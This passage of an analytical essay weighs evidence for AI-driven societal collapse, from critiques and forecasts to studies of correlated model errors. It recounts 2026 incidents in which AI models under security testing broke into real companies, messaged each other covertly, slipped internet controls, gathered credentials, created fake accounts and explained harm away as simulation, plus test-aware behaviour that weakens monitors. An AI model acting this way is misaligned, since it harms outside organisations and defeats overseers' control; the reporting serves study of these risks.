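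- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to solve problems that affect everyone else.
- False information and distrust could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

Each of these four effects would lower r, the fraction of damage that people repair, in the calculation above. Bales goes beyond listing separate harms by giving reasons why repair might slow down as harms increase. He does not estimate the size of any of the effects.

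The catastrophes he then describes are an extreme concentration of power, a world in which AI systems make the central decisions, and a takeover by AI, which he thinks would be easier in a society already in crisis. Most of these are not collapses. Bales acknowledges, for example, that a dictator with unprecedented control over a population has plenty of state capacity. In a footnote he mentions the possibility that weaker societies would be more vulnerable to pandemics or nuclear war. This route fits collapse best, because AI would not have to cause the final shock.

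Bales does not claim that a polycrisis is likely. He compares his approach with that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without first proving that it will.

### A critique from the social sciences

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues treat society as too passive. He accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that society has to adjust to it. In his reading, their accounts include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that limits them, and people move towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds hard to reconcile with history.

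Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is true, just as customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Beliefs can also lead to organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals who lose work to AI may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

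Jedlička doubts that people everywhere would lose influence along the same path, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently. Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, such as the British law of 1846 that settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. He adds that people may react to AI in opposite ways, some becoming attached to artificial companions and others resisting what they see as a threat to their freedom. He imagines hostility between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost work or status because of it.

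He uses these mechanisms to develop the idea of a "social singularity", a play on the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive. A social singularity would occur when people's expectation of such progress became strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the technology existed. Predicting a technological singularity could then lead people to prevent it.

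The criticism that both accounts treat people as passive is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots and wars, and she allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues expect some people to resist, but think that competitors who use more AI will displace them. Still, resistance in both accounts either fails or makes matters worse, and neither explains well why it could not succeed. Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people will resist than that resistance will work, because the machine-breakers mostly lost.

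His critique is also more reassuring about disempowerment than about collapse, because a strong movement against AI could stop people from losing control, but a violent conflict between its supporters and opponents could destroy a state. Jedlička accepts that such conflict may be violent. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupted them, and warns that having escaped earlier technological traps does not guarantee escaping this one. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes are.

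### Adaptation, offsetting benefits and other causes

Many economists would say that societies adapt. Bales notes that AI could raise demand for workers by making them more productive, and could create new jobs, as computers did in technical support. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually do those too. Whether they are right depends on how capable and cheap AI becomes. Even if they are right about the distant future, workers and governments might have anywhere from a few years to decades to adjust.

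AI could also offset some of the harm it does. The same tools that help hackers find flaws can help defenders repair them, and AI can detect some phishing emails and disinformation. A dramatic accident might lead to strict rules that prevent other accidents. Bales mentions these possibilities but sets them aside to study cases in which things go badly wrong. That is reasonable for a stress test, but his argument therefore cannot show that the harms will outweigh the benefits.

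One reply is that benefits offset harms only if they reach the same weak point. Better medical diagnosis would not help a power company that cannot restart its grid. A large gain in average income could also hide the loss of a few abilities that a society needs only in an emergency. The objection is still strong against arguments that add up the harms without counting the repairs.

It may also be impossible to isolate AI's contribution to a collapse. If a country fell apart in 2040, historians would have to consider its debts, wars, ageing population and climate as well. They still dispute how much drought or invasion contributed to much older collapses. On an accumulative account, AI's contribution would be even harder to isolate because AI would act through other causes, for example by deepening a political conflict that began for unrelated reasons.

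Researchers can test individual causal links without estimating how much each cause contributed to a whole collapse, as Yanagizawa-Drott did for radio in Rwanda. For example, they could compare hospitals that adopted an AI system early with similar hospitals that adopted it late, and see which recovered faster from a cyberattack. This method fails when a change affects everyone at once, because there is no comparison group. The interactions that matter most to the accumulative argument may be of that kind.

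Kasirzadeh answers a related objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She regards the complexity as an advantage because it reflects how the world works and shows where monitoring is needed. But a complicated account isn't useful for prediction if it fits every outcome. She leaves the choice of critical thresholds to later work, and calls for computer simulations and tests against historical data. Until somebody does that work, her hypothesis is more useful as a reason to collect data than as a forecast.

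### Shared errors

Like the claim about capability thresholds, the accumulative argument can be tested only if its defenders name something to measure. They could measure how well separate institutions catch one another's mistakes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity has been resilient in the past because its many parts failed in different ways. Two independent safety checks that each miss 10 per cent of faults will together miss only 1 per cent, but if both rely on AI models with the same blind spots, they could together miss as many as 10 per cent.

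*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying from several suppliers may therefore give less protection against shared errors as models improve.

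Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to screen applicants for the same job, with each employer interviewing the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20 per cent got none. Similar judgements can therefore remove applicants' second chances, though some of the agreement may be justified, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere.

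Operators can somewhat reduce shared errors by combining models that differ from one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a computer could compress their answers together, a sign of shared structure in the text. Models whose answers differed more were less likely to share wrong answers on ten unrelated groups of tests, though the relationship was modest (an average correlation of −0.22). Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

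Both experiments used questions with fixed answers, and neither examined hospitals, banks or power grids. Tieman and Markou mention a 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took part in a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face without any operator's approval, and few refused. Similar systems can evidently fail together outside a test. Nobody has yet shown that shared errors have made a whole society less able to cope with shocks.

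### Recovery time after shocks

If accumulated damage is weakening a society, it should take longer and longer to recover from similar shocks. Ecologists call this pattern critical slowing down and use it as a sign that an ecosystem is losing resilience. *Resilience* (2026) explains that when recovery becomes slow enough, the next shock may arrive before the system has returned to normal. Recovery time is therefore a direct way to estimate r in the earlier calculation.

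No established record shows how long institutions take to recover from disruptions caused by AI. To create one, researchers would need to compare shocks of similar size, since larger cyberattacks take longer to repair, and know how heavily each institution relied on AI before the attack. If recovery slowed most in the institutions that relied most on AI, that would support the accumulative argument. Stable or faster recovery would count against it, at least for that kind of shock.

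The closest substitutes measure how prepared a society is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope in an emergency and its capacity to adapt over time. For cyberattacks, these include how quickly organisations install security updates and how many specialists are available.

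Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia. They found possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and better security practices across government, but could not say whether the country was resilient enough because they had no standard for this. Up-to-date figures were often hard to find. The assessment also covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether resilience is rising or falling. Repeating the assessment every year would be more informative than producing a more elaborate single score.

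Some losses may not appear in national statistics. An expert on food and water interviewed for *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warned that relying too heavily on any one technique makes farming less resilient. A farmer who follows an AI system's advice may get better harvests for years while forgetting how to manage without it, and the harvest figures would not show this loss until the system failed.

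### Decisions that people can still reverse

The most useful measure of disempowerment would be the share of important decisions that people could still take back from AI systems in practice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking related quantities, such as AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These would show how much people have delegated but not whether they could reverse the delegation, since a company that lets software make every purchase might still be able to replace it within a day.

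*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the closest large study of actual use, looks at individuals. It used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for any that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. In some, people repeatedly asked for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

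In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the rise could reflect a change in who gave feedback. Users rated the moderate or severe cases more highly than the average conversation, which suggests that commercial pressure may not correct the problem. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what users did next. The results give little evidence of whether a ministry or a bank could overrule its AI systems.

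*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that even for armed forces, researchers lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, and suggests following institutions over time to detect it early. Institutions could test for it by switching off an AI system for a day and counting how many decisions staff could still make well. Ukrainian engineers passed a real test of this kind in 2015, when they restored power by hand. If utilities, hospitals and government offices repeated the test every year, a steady fall in the results would show that people were losing the ability to take back control, even while everything appeared to be working.

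## What tests and incidents with present AI systems show

Researchers can test an AI system much more easily than they can test a whole society. Most of their results therefore concern the start of the causal chain: whether a system can do something dangerous, and whether it will do so without being asked. In 2026 some evidence also came from outside the laboratory, when AI models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests.

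In 2023, when much less evidence was available, the researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that AI systems might cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power against people's wishes. She found strong experimental evidence that systems exploit loopholes in the goals people set for them. For power-seeking, she found strong conceptual arguments but no public example of a real system doing it. She called the evidence concerning but inconclusive.

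### Help with making biological weapons

Language models outscore experts on some written biology tests, which raises the fear that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading language models without the filters that block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

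Four people in the language-model group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the language-model group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. More of the language-model group also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that a language model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

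The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people completed them, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

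Making a weapon would be harder than the trial's tasks in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But a trained biologist might benefit more from a language model than a novice, because novices often cannot tell when its advice is wrong. The models used in the trial are also now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

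Developers have since become more cautious. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic was judging its own products in both cases, and neither judgement shows that a novice with a chatbot could now make a working weapon.

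Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This is evidence that some people intend to misuse AI models in this way, but it does not show what would have happened if the company had not intervened.

### Hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its ability to hack. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The distinction between exploiting and finding flaws matters because owners can install an update to fix a known flaw, but no update exists for a flaw that only the attacker knows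 about.

That summer, OpenAI's models found and combined several previously unknown flaws in software that real companies were using. This is more direct evidence that models can find such flaws than a test score is, though it comes from one episode in which many copies of a model worked for days. Other models entered real systems that same summer through weak passwords and other basic faults. None of these break-ins shows that a model could shut down a power grid. Grid operators use specialised equipment, and they can sometimes restore power by hand, as the Ukrainian engineers did in 2015.

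### Break-ins during security tests

Developers often measure a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model is supposed to work inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Developers usually switch off some safeguards for these tests, because they would learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses to hack. In the first seven months of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta went beyond such exercises and attacked real targets.

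| Model | Who ran the test environment | What the model did | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Left the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face | Access to dozens of servers and some private data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Irregular | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target | Stolen login details and user data, deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Irregular | Published malicious software in a public code library | The software ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's database |
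| Unreleased Anthropic model | Irregular | Broke into an unrelated company, then stopped | Unauthorised access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Irregular | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorised access |
| An OpenAI model | Irregular | Attacked a website with the same name as the fictional target | None known beyond the site's own data |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | Broke into an unnamed company | Changes to the company's internal systems |
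| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AI Security Institute | Misused outside accounts and services, and tried to plant malicious code | No real-world harm |

The most serious case was the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. Copies of an unreleased model that were stuck on these tasks found a way to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work separately. They got past the controls that kept them off the internet and began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. Over several days they gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details for the company's messaging service and a limited amount of private data. Copies of GPT-5.6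 Sol also put some private test data in a public dataset. None of this raised the models' scores. Many already had the answer, but their written reasoning showed that they wrongly expected the test to check how they had found it.

Six of the eight incidents in the table happened because Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, had mistakenly left the test environments it built connected to the internet. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a spokesperson for Irregular said Meta's case was the same problem that Anthropic had already disclosed and did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. These six cases are therefore weak evidence that models can escape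 from a secure environment, but better evidence of what models may do when they are given internet access by mistake.

During cyber testing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave models internet access so that they could download tools. The instructions named the networks that the models could attack, but did not explain how they could use the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst of these, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 events that AISI identified.

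The missing safeguards differed. AISI had switched off the filters that block hacking. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without these filters or the usual monitoring for misuse. OpenAI had not applied the instructions, filters and automatic reviews that restrain its models in public use, or switched on the system that searches a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. When OpenAI later repeated the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face incident, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made attacks on the surrounding infrastructure rarer, in some cases at least 100 times rarer. Ordinary users are therefore much less likely to see such behaviour, but this depends on someone remembering to switch the protections on.

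In all these cases people had told the models to hack something, so the intrusions are poor evidence of how a model would behave when writing a report or booking a flight. But nobody had told the models to attack the organisations they broke into. The models initiated those attacks, in the sense used for the hypothetical grid failure, although human mistakes made most of the attacks possible.

### Why the models attacked real targets

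Anthropic's first explanation, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The instructions had said there was no internet access, so a model could reasonably mistake a real company for part of the exercise. The unreleased research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

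Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in September, after its researchers restarted the models from various points in the original runs, sometimes with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to stop Mythos 5 until it was unmistakable, although the model wrote more often that it might cause real harm. Copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer output without the earlier steps were much more likely to identify it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The research model's decision to stop also seemed to be chance, because it continued the attack in most of the repeated runs.

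AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion from simulated versions of their own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

Training may be part of the cause, because a model rewarded for completing tasks can learn to cheat if cheating also earns the reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on making biological weapons when the program marking its work would reward this. The same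 model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but Anthropic does not claim that such training fully explains the real incidents. When the company checked its actual training tasks in April, it found problems with more than a tenth of them.

The Hugging Face incident also partly fills the gap that Hadshar found in 2023. OpenAI reported that some copies of its model stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, login details and information that might help the whole group. This resembles power-seeking, because the copies were acquiring generally useful resources instead of solving the problem they had been set. But the group was not pursuing a long-term plan. The copies got in one another's way, some refused to take part, and they had started out trying to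 pass a test. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise.

### How quickly people noticed and intervened

The incidents also provide evidence about whether people intervene effectively, which is a later link in the chain. People usually contained the activity quickly once they noticed it, but they often noticed it late. AISI began its test on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the activity within about an hour. Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August. It could reach only two of the three organisations in its July account, and neither had noticed that anyone had broken in.

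In late May, one team at OpenAI saw a model leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what this behaviour meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the messages. By 8 July the models had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's security system raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI connected the two events the next day, stopped the tests and locked away the model.

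Both companies say their current monitoring would have done better. OpenAI found that its system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. However, its engineers had improved the monitor using what they learned from the incident, which made this an easy test. Anthropic found that its new system for blocking dangerous actions reliably caught the behaviour in its own cases. A separate monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because it relied on the model's written claim that everything was simulated. Such a monitor can fail whenever a model's explanations are wrong, even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

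The table probably understates how often models misbehave. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. Some were failed attempts, and others came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. The more serious ones included a breach of an Australian government website and the online posting of 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. In October, Willison (2026) quoted a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government website, which did not process them.

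The number of incidents depends heavily on how many runs people examine. If a company runs a million tests and 1 per cent go wrong, it will have 10,000 incidents, though most may be trivial. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further break-ins as severe as the first four. This makes it unlikely that those records contain many more such cases, but an automatic search can miss some, as Anthropic's first search missed the January case.

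### Whether test results predict behaviour in use

A test can exaggerate a danger by creating a situation that rarely occurs. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise that nobody could solve within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. In the company's July review of real tests, six of 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. In most of those runs, the model had no comparable opportunity or reason to break in. The 80 and 30 per cent figures estimate how often the models act harmfully once they are in that unusual situation. To judge the overall danger, people also need to know how often the situation arises.

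The results for the newest models look much better. In November 2026 Help Net Security reported on a test in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5, released two months earlier, did so in 3.3 per cent. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

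The improvement is less reassuring if the models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as people intend.

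Suppose Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96 per cent of the sandbox scenarios. If suspicion made no difference, it would break the rules in 3.1 per cent of scenarios whether or not it suspected a test. But if it broke the rules only when it didn't suspect a test, all the violations would fall in the other 4 per cent of scenarios, and it would break the rules in about 78 per cent of those. The same overall result could therefore mean very different behaviour outside a test. Researchers can narrow the range only by measuring how suspicion changes a model's behaviour.

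Anthropic has measured how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices, but has apparently given little or no estimate of whether this makes its behaviour better or worse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company found signs of such an effect in 43 per cent of one set of test records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 did almost as well in the sandbox tests with less of this awareness, which is slight evidence that growing awareness does not explain the whole improvement.

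Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 repeatedly justified attacking real organisations by writing that they were simulated. A model might therefore behave more dangerously in a test than in ordinary use, where it has more reason to think its actions have real consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model wrote that nothing was real, because a model can make the same mistake when the targets are real, as Mythos 5 did.

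The simulated nuclear crises can also produce both kinds of error. A model that launches missiles in a game may be more careful when dealing with a real government, and good behaviour may mean that the model recognised that the crisis was simulated. Tests that closely resemble ordinary work, together with records of what models do in actual use, would reduce both errors. The 2026 intrusions are valuable evidence partly because they affected real companies.

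### Loss of control

In February 2026, before any of these incidents had become public, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. They also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was to happen eventually. AI agents could then reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, they wrote.

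The incidents since then are a reason to take the risk more seriously. Anthropic's models worked on their attacks for between 10 and 34 hours without help. This shows that models can persist with a harmful course of action for a long time, although those hours are not directly comparable with half an hour of human work. OpenAI's models worked around new restrictions and co-operated without permission. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said present abilities made loss-of-control incidents possible.

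The Hugging Face incident was a temporary failure of control, not a lasting loss that would be very difficult or impossible to reverse. The models still ran on OpenAI's computers, and staff could switch them off. A lasting loss of control would require models to keep running after their developers tried to stop them, for example by copying themselves to computers elsewhere and paying for them. Anthropic reported in July that its models had not copied themselves to outside computers or deliberately tried to escape, and in September that they had never tried to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 did try to find money during its intrusion, but only to pay for a phone number it needed for the attack.

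### Links that still have no direct evidence

These tests and incidents show that some AI systems can start a harmful process that nobody ordered, and that real organisations can suffer as a result. There is much less evidence about the later steps towards collapse. The earlier illustration gave each of five later steps an even chance, and its estimate of 3 per cent assumed that a hazardous process had already begun. The incidents make that assumption more realistic, but they do little to change the estimated odds of most of the later steps.

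Nobody has observed an AI system cause damage that spread from one essential service to another. The widest spread in the 2026 incidents came from software that Mythos 5 published, which reached 15 systems in about an hour before the code library's security checks removed it. Its removal is mildly reassuring about existing defences, but the model was trying to reach only one target. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which people wrote to spread automatically, did far more damage.

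There is also no direct evidence that people would fail to stop a much larger attack. In every case here, people regained control once they understood what was happening, but only a few organisations were affected, and the people responding still had working power, telephones and computers. For biological weapons, Hong and colleagues tested laboratory skills, but not whether anyone could obtain dangerous material, produce it in quantity and release it, or whether health authorities could contain the outbreak.

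There is no direct evidence involving AI for the final links, a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a failure to recover, and researchers could not ethically create it. They can safely test parts of these links by simulating how failures spread through a particular country's grid, practising how to restore hospitals without their computers, or measuring how long it takes to detect an unexpected disease.

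## Forecasts of catastrophe, and the observations that would change them

Researchers cannot run experiments on the last steps towards a collapse, so they also ask people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The published answers range from less than one in a million to more than three in four, partly because people were answering different questions. None of the main forecasts is specifically about civilisational collapse. The closest measure is the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which would not be a collapse if governments and economies soon recovered.

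### Tournaments, surveys and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar counts 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or related subjects. The participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

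AI experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about six times as likely as superforecasters did, and the debates did little to bring their forecasts closer. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe was at least four times as likely as extinction from AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause, including AI, as 20 per cent among experts and 9 per cent among superforecasters.

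The largest survey of AI researchers, run by Katja Grace and colleagues in autumn 2023, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15 per cent of those contacted. Some were asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent and the mean about 16 per cent. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so rating it more likely is a mistake, which Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters also made. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so the survey gives no separate figure for either, and none for a collapse from which people recover.

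The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now questions a fixed panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members, who come from industry, universities and policy. For FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

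| Who answered | Year | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts | 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament, AI experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
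| FRI panel, slow progress | 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% |
| FRI panel, rapid progress | 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 10% |

The panel's forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. Someone who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would get a combined estimate of 6 per cent. The speed of progress matters even more in the short term. The median expert's estimate for the period to 2030 is 0.08 per cent with slow progress and 1 per cent with rapid progress.

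The same panel thought much smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. But a tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50, so these forecasts are little guide to the chance of a catastrophe on that scale.

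A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study shows how much a headline can depend on the definition of catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that all 24 stayed above 5 per cent even if people took practical precautions. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 71 per cent, but they surely overlap, so the experts' answers imply a lower figure. The study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, a mark Hurricane Katrina passed in 2005 without threatening civilisation.

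### Personal warnings in autumn 2026

In September 2026 PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) reported that warnings from inside the AI industry had revived the debate over whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. Jacob Coxon put the danger at 10 per cent within a decade. In late November the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic published a warning addressed to his loved ones, which Deccan Chronicle reported under the headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026).

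These are individual judgements, and alarmed people are more likely to publish a number than people who are not. Insiders may know more about unreleased systems than outsiders do, but they also work with colleagues who share their assumptions. A "risk to humanity" could mean extinction, lasting loss of control or severe damage to infrastructure and jobs, and 50 per cent would be a far bolder claim about the first than about the last. Jurkovic's warning is easier to check than most because it has a date. If 2030 passed without the event he had in mind, that would be evidence against his estimate by a factor of two, provided he had defined the event beforehand.

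### Carlsmith's six steps

Some forecasters explain how they reached their estimates. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. He considered AI systems that can outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them.

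| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
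| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probability of all six is the product:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This estimate is about 5 per cent and covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power, so a pandemic started by a person with an AI tool would be an additional risk. The first four steps alone give about a 14 per cent chance of more than $1 trillion of damage. That would be an enormous loss, but it is only about 1 per cent of a year's world output and far from a collapse.

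The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The next table varies only the third step (how hard safe systems are to build) and the fifth (whether the damage grows into permanent loss of power).

| Third step | Fifth step at 10% | Fifth step at 40% | Fifth step at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
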